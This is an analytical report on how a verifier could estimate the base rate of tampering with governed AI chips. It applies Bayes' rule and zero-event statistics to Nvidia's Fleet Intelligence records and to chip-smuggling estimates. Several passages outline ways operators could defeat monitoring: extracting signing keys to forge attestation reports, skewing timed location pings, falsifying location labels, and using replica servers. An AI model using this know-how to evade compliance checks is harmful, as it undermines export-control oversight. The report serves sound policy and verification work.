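# Estimating the prior probability of tampering with governed AI chips without historical data

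## What a prior for chip tampering is, and why an alarm needs one

A governed AI chip is an AI accelerator (a processor that data centres use to train and run large AI models) with a mechanism that reports or limits how or where it is used. The mechanism may be in the hardware, the firmware (the low-level software built into a device) or ordinary software. The main uses for governments are enforcing export controls, so that chips sold to a buyer in one country do not end up in another, and checking compliance with possible future agreements to limit AI development. Both uses need a verifier to review the chips' reports and decide when to act. The verifier could be a regulator, a treaty inspectorate or a chip maker acting for either. The operator is the company or state body that holds and runs the chips.

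Some operators will have reasons to tamper with a chip's governance mechanism, which means deliberately disabling, altering or deceiving it. Chips and networks also fail on their own, and a remote verifier may not be able to tell these failures from tampering. To judge an anomaly, the verifier therefore needs some idea of how common tampering is. The prior is the probability of tampering that the verifier assigns before seeing evidence from a particular chip. It is an estimate of the base rate, the actual frequency of tampering in a stated population and period. Governed AI chips have no incident record from which to calculate a base rate, so the verifier has to set the prior another way.

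### Mechanisms in use and mechanisms on paper

The location check is the mechanism closest to wide use. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times how long it takes to get back a reply signed with the chip's secret key. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip over fibre of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is ambiguous, because it may come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a congested network.

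Signed reports of chip state, called attestation, cover a different weakness. The chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result, which the verifier compares with the values expected from an unaltered chip. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already produce such reports, and customers use them to check the machines they rent. Usage limits would go further by making a chip slow down or stop without a valid licence, or by preventing it from joining a cluster above a certain size. Tamper-evident packaging is a seal or enclosure that shows damage once someone has opened it. For enforcing rules on AI chips, usage limits and tamper-evident packaging remain largely proposals.

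Tracking software, by contrast, is already on the market. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia announced on November 30 that its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, companies that rent out AI computing, must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia set this condition as a seller, and as of December 4, 2026, no US statute required such a mechanism on exported AI chips.

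The Chip Security Act would change this. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would make exporters build security mechanisms into the chip supply chain, potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's May cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The bill left committee on March 26, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Its supporters then turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by mid-July the Senate's version was set to include three export-control bills: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act.

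House and Senate leaders have since agreed to include all three measures. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and he gave it on December 3, according to Faisal. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report, describes the endorsement as only a signal of support. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text and the measures were not law. Of the three, only the Chip Security Act deals with governed chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

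The likely content appears in an earlier public text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which offered the Chip Security Act as an addition to the House defence bill on June 28. The final wording may differ. Under the June text, Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a mechanism on each covered chip sent to or moved within a foreign country. If the bill became law this month, the requirement would begin by December 2027. Acceptable mechanisms include periodic audits at the customer's site, periodic attestations by a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, and location checks by ping through a landmark server. Here "attestation" means a company's statement about its inventory, rather than a statement signed by a chip. A chip covered only by audits and company statements has no mechanism on it to tamper with, although the people counting the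 chips can still be deceived.

The June text also provides that it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It excludes chips inside the United States and chips not meant for data centres. If the final law keeps these limits, the first large population of governed chips will be exported data-centre chips in foreign hands, with checks that run in software or firmware. A base rate for that population may not hold for chips with sealed enclosures under a treaty.

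### What counts as tampering

Huizenga's amendment describes tampering as efforts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" a chip security mechanism, and it covers attempts as well as successes. This report uses the term in a similar sense. Intent separates tampering from a fault. For example, a verifier stops receiving reports whenever an operator's firewall blocks the reporting software, but this is tampering only if the operator blocked it deliberately, such as to move a chip undetected.

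The amendment's reporting rule covers both tampering and broken equipment. Commerce could require companies to notify it whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, once they have had a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Some of those notifications would involve evidence of tampering, but most could be due to broken equipment.

Smuggling a chip is a separate act from tampering with it. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on December 3 that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China. A smuggler who ships an ordinary server through an intermediary breaks the export rule without altering anything on the chip. If the chip had a working location check and the smuggler left it alone, the check would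 correctly detect the violation, but the case would not add to the count of tampered chips.

Hiding a chip is different from tampering with one. An operator might keep chips off every register, buy them from a maker that installs no mechanism, or run them in a building the verifier does not know about. No alarm sounds, because the verifier is not expecting a report. Such chips matter a great deal to whether a rule works, but a prior for tampering does not cover them. The boundary is less clear when an operator registers a chip, declares it scrapped and keeps using it. This is tampering if the operator disabled the mechanism to support the false declaration, but closer to hiding if the operator only falsified the inventory and unplugged the chip from the network.

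### One alarm, two meanings

Suppose that a check has a detection probability of 99%, meaning that it raises an alarm on 99 of every 100 tampered chips, and a false alarm probability of 1%, meaning that it also raises one on 1 of every 100 untampered chips. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a chip with an alarm is in fact a tampered one. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

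odds of tampering after the alarm = odds of tampering before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is under tampering than without it. Here it is 0.99 divided by 0.01, or 99. With a prior of 1 in 10,000 the odds before the alarm are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 99 gives 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, which is a probability of about 1%. With a prior of 1 in 100 the odds before the alarm are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 99 makes them even: the alarm means tampering half the time. The same arithmetic in a population of one million chips looks like this:

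| Prior per chip | Tampered chips | Alarms on tampered chips | Alarms on untampered chips | Chance that an alarm means tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

The check is the same in every row. In the top row, the verifier would investigate about a hundred chips for each tampered one it found, and an accusation based on the alarm alone would nearly always be wrong. In the bottom row, the same accusation would be right about half the time. Whether either situation justifies an investigation also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake, which the later calculation for a fleet of 100,000 chips covers.

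Better evidence can make up for a low prior. A second alarm on the same chip, from a check of the same quality, would multiply the odds by 99 again and raise the probability in the top row from about 1% to just under 50%. This holds only if the two checks go wrong for unrelated reasons. A congested cable that slows one ping will probably slow the next, so a second slow ping over the same cable adds little evidence.

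A chip maker can measure the false alarm probability by running many untampered chips and counting the alarms. It can estimate the detection probability by paying engineers to attack the mechanism, though they will try only the attacks they think of. No comparable experiment can measure the prior, because it depends on what operators want and choose to do.

### Where the proposals stop

Published work on verifying rules for AI has mostly addressed detection rather than the prior. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model they are training, and calculates how many chips inspectors would have to sample to catch a forbidden training run. This calculation concerns the probability of detection given that a violation has happened. Mauricio Baker and colleagues' 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements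 on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, so that a cheater who defeats one layer still faces the rest. Both works aim to make cheating hard to get away with, and for that purpose they can assume that a determined cheater exists.

A search in December 2026 found no proposal that gives a numerical estimate of how often operators would tamper. The search may have missed one, and a government may hold an unpublished estimate.

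The draft legislation has a similar gap. Huizenga's amendment would have Commerce assess how susceptible each mechanism is to tampering and what it would cost to tamper at scale, but it doesn't call for an estimate of how often tampering happens. It does let Commerce vary the required mechanism by region and party according to the risk of diversion, which amounts to acting on different priors for different customers, but only for diversion. The Congressional Budget Office comes closest to forecasting frequency. It expects that "very few additional people and entities" would be affected by penalties under the bill. But that forecast was made to estimate revenue and covers penalties for every kind of export violation, and the number of penalties would stay small if tampering were common but rarely caught.

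The Chip Security Act could eventually produce some of the missing data. A base rate needs a count of tampering cases and a count of the chips and operators among which they occurred. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House committee passed in March, in which the final rule "includes" a duty to report failed checks and evidence of tampering. In the June amendment, the rule "may include" one. The count of chips and operators would come from a record of each exported chip's location and user, but Rehman objects that the bill lets the Commerce Department keep such a record and doesn't require it to. Both counts may therefore depend on the department's discretion.

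### Per chip, per operator, per year

The example above used a prior per chip. A prior given only as "1 in 10,000" is ambiguous because it doesn't state the unit, and the same rate per chip can correspond to very different rates per operator. Suppose 200 operators each hold 5,000 governed chips, and on average 100 of these one million chips are newly tampered with each year, or 1 in 10,000. If 100 operators each alter one chip a year, half of all operators tamper in a given year. If one operator alters 100 chips a year, the share is 1 in 200. If one operator alters its whole fleet of 5,000, but this happens only once in 50 years, the chance that a given operator tampers in a given year is 1 in 10,000.

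The most useful unit for comparing cases is the operator-year rate, the probability that an operator tampers with at least some of its governed chips in one year. This unit fits because operators decide whether to tamper, and most of the available history is about how companies, states or vehicle owners behaved over several years.

An operator's chips are not independent, because the same owner and technical staff control them all, with the same motive and probably the same method of tampering. A per-chip probability therefore can't be converted into a per-operator one by assuming independence. If each of an operator's 5,000 chips had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of being tampered with, the probability of at least one tampered chip would be 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%. In practice, an operator that has worked out how to defeat the mechanism on one chip can often do the same to the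 rest, and an operator with no wish to cheat will tamper with none. Finding one tampered chip should therefore sharply raise the verifier's estimate for the others in the same building. A cluster of alarms does not by itself point to tampering, though, because faults also cluster, and one bad firmware update can set off a thousand alarms overnight.

Time matters as well. An alarm concerns the state of a chip now, while the operator-year rate counts what happens over a year. If operators hold fleets of similar size, a rough conversion is:

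prior per chip on a given day ≈ operator-year rate × share of the operator's chips affected × years that the tampering lasts

If the tampering rate is 1% per operator-year, a tenth of the chips are affected and the tampering lasts three months, the prior is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 1 in 4,000. If the tampering lasted two years, the prior would be eight times as high. So a verifier that is slow to find tampering should start from a higher prior.

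### Three factors behind the operator-year rate

No one has directly observed the operator-year rate for governed AI chips, but it can be split into three factors that other fields have studied: the chance that an operator wants to break the rule, the chance that such an operator chooses tampering over other routes, and the chance that an operator who chooses tampering carries out the attempt. The rate is the product of the three, and because each factor is conditional on the one before it, they need not be independent. With invented figures, if 10% of operators want to break the rule in a given year, 5% of those choose tampering, and half of those carry out the attempt, the rate is 0.25%, or 1 in 400. Errors also multiply, so if each factor could be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction.

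The middle factor is the easiest to overlook, and the mechanism itself can change it. A smuggler moving servers that have no location check has no need to tamper. Once the check is there, the smuggler must defeat it, keep the chip from responding or get the computing another way. For example, a Chinese firm can rent chips in an overseas data centre and use them remotely, which the AI Overwatch Act also targets, according to Faisal. Closing these other routes by law makes tampering relatively more attractive, while a mechanism that is hard to defeat pushes operators back towards them. A tampering frequency from a period when different routes were open therefore can't be applied unchanged.

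The later cases inform different factors. Smuggling to China is evidence about the first factor, the wish to break the rule, and about the routes that compete with tampering in the second. Arms control treaties are relevant to the first factor when the operator is a state. Diesel emissions controls are the closest match for the second and third factors, because owners had to carry a device and some chose to disable it. The US bioterrorism risk assessment offers a way to estimate the second factor from an attacker's incentives. The 2005 Lugar survey asked experts for a probability directly, which corresponds to guessing the product of all three factors at once. Nuclear safeguards use alarms that don't depend on any of the three. Fleet Intelligence is the only case that involves AI chips already running monitoring software, so it is the only one whose records might show tampering itself.

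## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: what an absence of reported tampering shows

Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI accelerator). The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by November 30, 2026, when Nvidia announced the requirement for neoclouds outside the United States.

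A news search in December 2026 returned no published finding of tampering with the tool. Zero cases among 100,000 chips is much weaker evidence for a very low prior than it appears, because detection is weak and a small number of operators control the chips.

### From maintenance to compliance

Nvidia designed the tool for maintenance. In December 2025, it first described the software as an opt-in service for keeping data centres running and stated that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. General release followed in 2026. By early November 2026, Southeast Asian computing providers reportedly had to register with the service to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* says the tool was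 "largely an opt-in service" until the November 30 announcement.

The agent reports power use, temperature, utilisation, hardware errors, and driver and firmware versions. According to Nvidia's product post, it also runs an integrity check daily or on demand, in which a separate Nvidia service verifies the chip's signed attestation report and returns a pass or a fail. This check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older Hopper chips send the other data without it.

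How the tool establishes location is less clear. According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters in 2025 that it could indicate which country a chip is in. Yet in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, customers assign each machine to a location group themselves. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026) reports that the tool's records feed US export audits. If an audit relied on the customer's own labels, a customer could deceive the auditors just by entering a false label.

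Neither the product post nor the user guide gives a count of failed integrity checks. The lack of published findings could therefore mean that no tampering occurred, that the tool missed it, or that Nvidia or its customers treated failed checks as faults or kept them private.

### From zero cases to a probability

Suppose for now that every case of tampering would become public, and that each chip independently has the same probability *p* of having been tampered with. The chance of seeing no cases among *n* chips is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives *np* ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. If *p* were any higher, the chance of seeing no cases would be less than 5%.

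Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), for complications they had not yet encountered, if *n* is above 30. For 100,000 chips, the bound is 0.003%, or three chips in the whole fleet.

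A verifier applying Bayes' rule needs an estimate as well as a bound. The usual method is to choose a starting distribution over the possible values of *p* and update it with the record. A convenient family is the beta distribution, whose two parameters, *a* and *b*, act like counts of tampered and untampered chips seen earlier. After *n* chips with no cases, the average value of *p* is:

estimate = *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

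Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of *p* as equally likely at the start, which corresponds to *a* = *b* = 1. The estimate is then 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.001% for 100,000 chips. However, a distribution that is uniform over *p* is not uniform over *p*² or the odds, so the meaning of "equally likely" depends on the scale. Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives consistent answers on every scale. For this problem it sets *a* = *b* = 0.5, and the estimate becomes 0.5/(*n* + 1), or about 0.0005%.

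The two estimates differ by a factor of two because, with no events, the numerator is just *a*, which the analyst chose. If 100 chips had been tampered with, the numerators would have been 101 and 100.5, and the choice of *a* would hardly have mattered. With no tampered chips, an analyst who started from *a* = 0.01 would get an estimate a hundred times lower than Laplace's from the same record. More clean chips lower all these estimates but leave the ratios between them almost unchanged.

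Statisticians have not agreed on one prior for cases with zero observed events. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen examined such cases in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008), and their *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009) supports the uniform prior among those meant to carry no information. One argument for it is that the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near zero, so it reinforces a record of zero events. John Quigley and Matthew Revie's 2011 paper on zero-failure data uses a worst-case argument to estimate the probability at roughly 1/(2.5*n*), or 0.0004% here.

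Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend putting real knowledge into the starting distribution. They also warn against using a 95% bound as a cautious estimate, because it can distort later decisions: "It is better to be candid than conservative." *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the distortion grows when an analyst combines several bounds. Multiplying 95% bounds for the three factors behind the operator-year rate would give a figure far more pessimistic than a 95% bound on the rate itself.

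### Tampering that the checks would miss

In practice, only some tampering would become public. If *d* is the chance that a tampered chip leads to a published finding, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). When *d* is 1%, the bound for 100,000 chips rises from 0.003% to 0.3%, or 300 chips. A perfect examination of 1,000 chips that found no tampering would give the same 0.3% bound.

*d* is probably low. The tool has no integrity check on Hopper chips. On newer chips the reports are signed, but *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) notes that someone with physical access could potentially extract the signing keys. An operator who did this could produce reports that look genuine. The paper proposes identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead, and its method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

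Timed location checks would add another way to detect deception. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates their effectiveness as high and puts their cost at under $1 million for firmware development, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. It also describes ways to defeat them. An operator can obscure a chip's position by sending traffic along a roundabout route, which lengthens the delay, or make a distant chip look close by using fast private fibre, which shortens it. Anyone who controls a landmark server can falsify the timing directly. The checks also miss diversion during shipping, because they can't work until a chip is installed and online.

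*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar judgment. It recommends a central system of timed checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, but warns that the shortcomings have received too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three, told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks in any of them.

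That result helps a government decide what to buy, but a zero-event bound requires the probability of detecting an operator who is trying to deceive the check. According to Bot Mutiny, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposes the Chip Security Act, called the act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. The claim that they may be infeasible is hard to reconcile with the prototype that Avellar and Grunewald describe, which already runs on Nvidia's H100 chips. "Untested" is fairer, since a working prototype doesn't show how often a determined operator would get past it.

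### Fifty decisions instead of 100,000

The bound of 0.003% also assumed that chips are independent. Nvidia's announcement doesn't give the number of operators, but suppose, for illustration, that the 100,000 chips belong to 50 operators with 2,000 each, and that each operator decides once whether to tamper. The record then contains 50 decisions, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/50, or 6% of operators.

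| Method | Formula | 100,000 independent chips | 50 independent operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (95% upper bound) | 3/*n* | 0.003% | 6% |
| Laplace estimate | 1/(*n* + 2) | 0.001% | 1.9% |
| Jeffreys estimate | 0.5/(*n* + 1) | 0.0005% | 1.0% |
| Quigley and Revie's estimate | 1/(2.5*n*) | 0.0004% | 0.8% |

The truth probably lies between the two columns, because an operator might tamper with some chips and leave the rest alone. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of chips per operator and *ρ* measures how alike an operator's chips are. If *ρ* is 1, each operator has tampered with all of its chips or none of them, and the effective sample is 50. Even if *ρ* is only 0.1, the effective sample is about 500 and the bound on the chip rate is roughly 0.6%, or 200 times the original figure.

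Clustered tampering may or may not be easier to detect. An operator who tampers with 2,000 chips, each with an independent 1% chance of exposure, is almost certain to be caught. But if the operator uses one method on all 2,000, so that they are exposed or missed together, the chance of being caught stays near 1%. In that case, the absence of reports from 50 operators can't rule out even that all 50 tampered.

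### Operators who volunteered

These corrections still assume that the enrolled operators are typical, which is unlikely. An operator planning to move chips to China had a strong reason to stay out of a voluntary tracking service. Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which is over four times the number of chips in the service.

Honest companies, however, had commercial reasons to join. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company expanding in Malaysia, who said the company would adopt the tool if doing so helped get GPU sales approved.

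Volunteers also had little reason to tamper. Before the tool was required, an operator who disliked it could uninstall it without breaking a rule. The new requirement will bring in operators who would not have volunteered, and it will give some of them a reason to tamper with the tool instead of uninstalling it. The absence of reported tampering among volunteers is therefore weak evidence about the operators a verifier will soon face.

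### How veterinarians demonstrate freedom from disease

Veterinary epidemiologists have a better method for interpreting negative results. A country that wants to export cattle may need to show that its herds are free of a disease, but it can't test every animal. In 1998, Angus Cameron and Chris Baldock published a formula for surveys that test only a sample. In 2007, Cameron, Tony Martin and Matthias Greiner extended the approach to combine different kinds of evidence over time.

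The epidemiologist first chooses a design prevalence, the lowest level of disease that the survey must be able to detect. For a random sample of *n* animals from a large population, the chance of finding the disease at that level is:

survey sensitivity = 1 − (1 − design prevalence × test sensitivity)^*n*

Test sensitivity is the chance that the test detects an infected animal. With a design prevalence of 1% and a test sensitivity of 90%, testing about 330 cattle gives a survey sensitivity of 95%. The formula assumes no false positives, so investigators follow up every positive result with more accurate tests.

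A negative survey then lowers the probability that the disease is present at the design prevalence. If survey sensitivity is 95%, a negative result is 20 times less likely when the disease is present at that level than when it is absent, so the odds of disease fall by a factor of 20. A prior probability of 50% would fall to about 5%, and a prior of 90% would fall to about 31%.

Before the next survey, each epidemiologist adds the chance that the disease has since entered the country. If that chance is 2% a year, their estimates rise to about 7% and 32%. A second negative survey cuts them to 0.4% and 2.3%. Both epidemiologists now think disease is unlikely, although their initial estimates were very different. The surveys can resolve much of their disagreement because each survey has a known chance of detecting the disease if it is present.

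For chips, the design prevalence is the lowest rate of tampering that the verifier needs to detect, and the chance of new disease corresponds to the chance that tampering begins during the year. For a single operator, that chance is the operator-year rate itself, so the method needs an estimate of it to carry conclusions from one year to the next. Frequent surveys make that estimate less important. A contagious disease rarely stays at a very low level for long, so a survey that misses it early will often find it later, whereas an operator can tamper with ten chips and stop there.

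### Random inspection

The same formula gives the sample size for a random inspection. If each examination has a 95% chance of detecting tampering on a tampered chip, the verifier can bound the tampering rate at 0.1% by examining about 3/(0.001 × 0.95), or roughly 3,200, randomly chosen chips and finding no tampering. This number hardly depends on the size of the fleet. It is about the same for a fleet of a million chips and slightly smaller for a fleet of 100,000, because no chip is drawn twice. The sample supports a tighter bound than checking 100,000 chips with a 1% chance of detection, because it amounts to about 3,000 effective examinations (3,200 × 0.95) compared with only 1,000 (100,000 × 0.01).

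Avellar and Grunewald describe how to carry out such an inspection without visiting every data centre. The verifier would draw serial numbers at random from a registry and require each operator to ship the selected chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. They argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace failed chips, at about 0.45% a year in one fleet of 1,056 GPUs. But a sample of 3,200 chips from a fleet of 100,000 is 3.2%, about seven times that rate. The argument is stronger for a fleet of a million, where the same sample is 0.32%.

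Even a few missing chips would weaken the result. If operators failed to return 32 of the 3,200 chips, the verifier could not claim a bound of 0.1%, because all 32, or 1% of the sample, might have been tampered with. The assumed 95% detection rate also needs testing. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, which alleges a scheme that used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. An inspector who only read serial numbers could have passed them. A verifier could measure the detection rate by secretly adding altered chips to the sample and counting how many the inspectors find.

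A simple random sample is also inefficient when operators decide whether to tamper. Suppose the verifier wants a 95% chance of catching any operator that has tampered with at least 10% of its chips. Examining about 30 random chips from each of the 50 operators is enough. That is 1,500 chips, less than half of the 3,200. Catching an operator that has tampered with only 1% takes about 310 chips per operator, or more than 15,000 in total. Veterinarians face the same choice when they set one design prevalence for animals within a herd and another for herds.

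### The operator-year rate

Estimating a tampering rate per operator-year from the Fleet Intelligence record requires an assumption about how long operators have used the tool. Martin dates Nvidia's product post to May, so suppose that 50 operators have used it for half a year on average, or 25 operator-years. If every tampering operator would have been publicly exposed, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 11% per operator-year. If half would have been, it is about 23%. If only one in ten would have been, the calculated bound exceeds 100%, so the record does not rule out any rate.

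At best, the absence of reported tampering is evidence against tampering rates above roughly 10% a year among operators who volunteered. It can't distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 0.01%, and it provides no upper bound for operators who didn't volunteer. The Laplace and Jeffreys estimates for 25 operator-years are 3.7% and 1.9%, but both mostly reflect the choice of prior distribution. A bound of 1% would require 300 operator-years without tampering and with perfect detection, such as six years of data from 50 operators.

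A verifier who follows the advice of Winkler, Smith and Fryback would start with a prior based on other knowledge. Suppose this knowledge suggests a rate of 1% per operator-year, and the verifier gives it the weight of 100 operator-years of observation (*a* = 1 and *b* = 99). Adding 25 operator-years from Fleet Intelligence with no reported tampering lowers the estimate only to 1/125, or 0.8%, even if detection was perfect. The estimate would still depend almost entirely on the evidence behind the original 1%.

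## AI chip smuggling to China: estimating evasion that mostly goes unseen

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still sold them to Chinese buyers. This smuggling is the largest body of evidence on how often companies that buy AI chips break rules about them. Most smuggling goes unseen, so researchers have to estimate the total from the cases that are discovered. A verifier with a handful of confirmed tampering cases would have to estimate the total amount of tampering in the same way.

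### From allegations to a total

The most detailed public estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. It measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Its median estimate is that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median equals about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. It corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips, close to the figure of over 450,000 that Tavenner cites.

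The calculation starts from Epoch AI's database of public allegations from 2024 and 2025, compiled from indictments and investigative journalism. Its twelve cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips, while the two largest make up nearly nine-tenths of the computing power. One is the alleged diversion of servers by people linked to Super Micro (141,000 H100-equivalents). The other is a set of chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore (111,000).

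Epoch AI then corrects for false or overstated allegations. For Super Micro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes anything from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips. It also reduces the total by about 20% for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divides by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has come to light, to account for unreported cases.

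A simplified version shows how much depends on this last step. Taking the midpoints for Super Micro and Megaspeed and the full amount for the other ten cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents, and the 20% reduction leaves 153,000. Dividing by different detection rates gives:

| Detection rate | Estimated total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
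| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's own version repeatedly samples each uncertain input at random and gives a median of 530,000 from the diversion evidence, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate reproduces nearly all of that interval.

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its median of about 25% partly on research into other offences, which suggests detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling resembles these offences more than drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier deals. This is plausible, but it means the central estimate depends largely on a judgment about which crimes are similar. Epoch AI also gives two upper limits for the detection rate, 80% in the main text and 60% in a note. The discrepancy affects only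 the low end of the estimated total, which would be 190,000 with the 80% limit and 255,000 with the 60% limit.

### A check from the resale market

Epoch AI made another estimate that does not use the detection rate. It multiplies the number of vendors selling restricted chips inside China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. The method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

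Reporters found 70 to 100 vendors in 2024, and Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 for that year. Its range for sales per vendor is about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the two ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, gives 120,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the figure to roughly 146,000. The full model gives a higher estimate because a few very large vendors raise the average.

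The resale method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. This allows a rough check of the assumed 25% detection rate. If the 153,000 H100-equivalents in the simplified calculation are the detected part of 700,000, the detection rate is about 22%. The ends of the interval correspond to rates of 67% and 7%, so the resale evidence is consistent with 25% but also with much higher or lower rates.

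Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each. This narrows the interval, as it should if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. But the estimates probably share some errors, because five of the twelve cases appear in both sets of evidence and the same news investigations inform both. The true uncertainty may therefore be wider than the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

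### What the other estimates count

Other estimates differ partly because they cover different things:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled into China | 2024 | 140,000 chips (median) |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China | Through 2025 | 466,000 chips, or 660,000 H100-equivalents (medians) |
| Grunewald | Smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely | To November 2026 | Almost half of China's AI computing capacity |
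| SemiAnalysis, November | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | To November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts |
| SemiAnalysis, December | Suspicious server trade in public statistics | 2026 | At least about $11 billion |

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure. Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent. CNAS found some separate support in 132 online listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

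*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) explains that Chinese companies can generally rent restricted chips in foreign data centres legally, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Chips rented this way should not count towards a rate of rule-breaking. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs) finds numerical patterns matching Blackwell chips in recent models from four Chinese developers, but the patterns don't show where the chips were, so they can't distinguish smuggling from legal rental.

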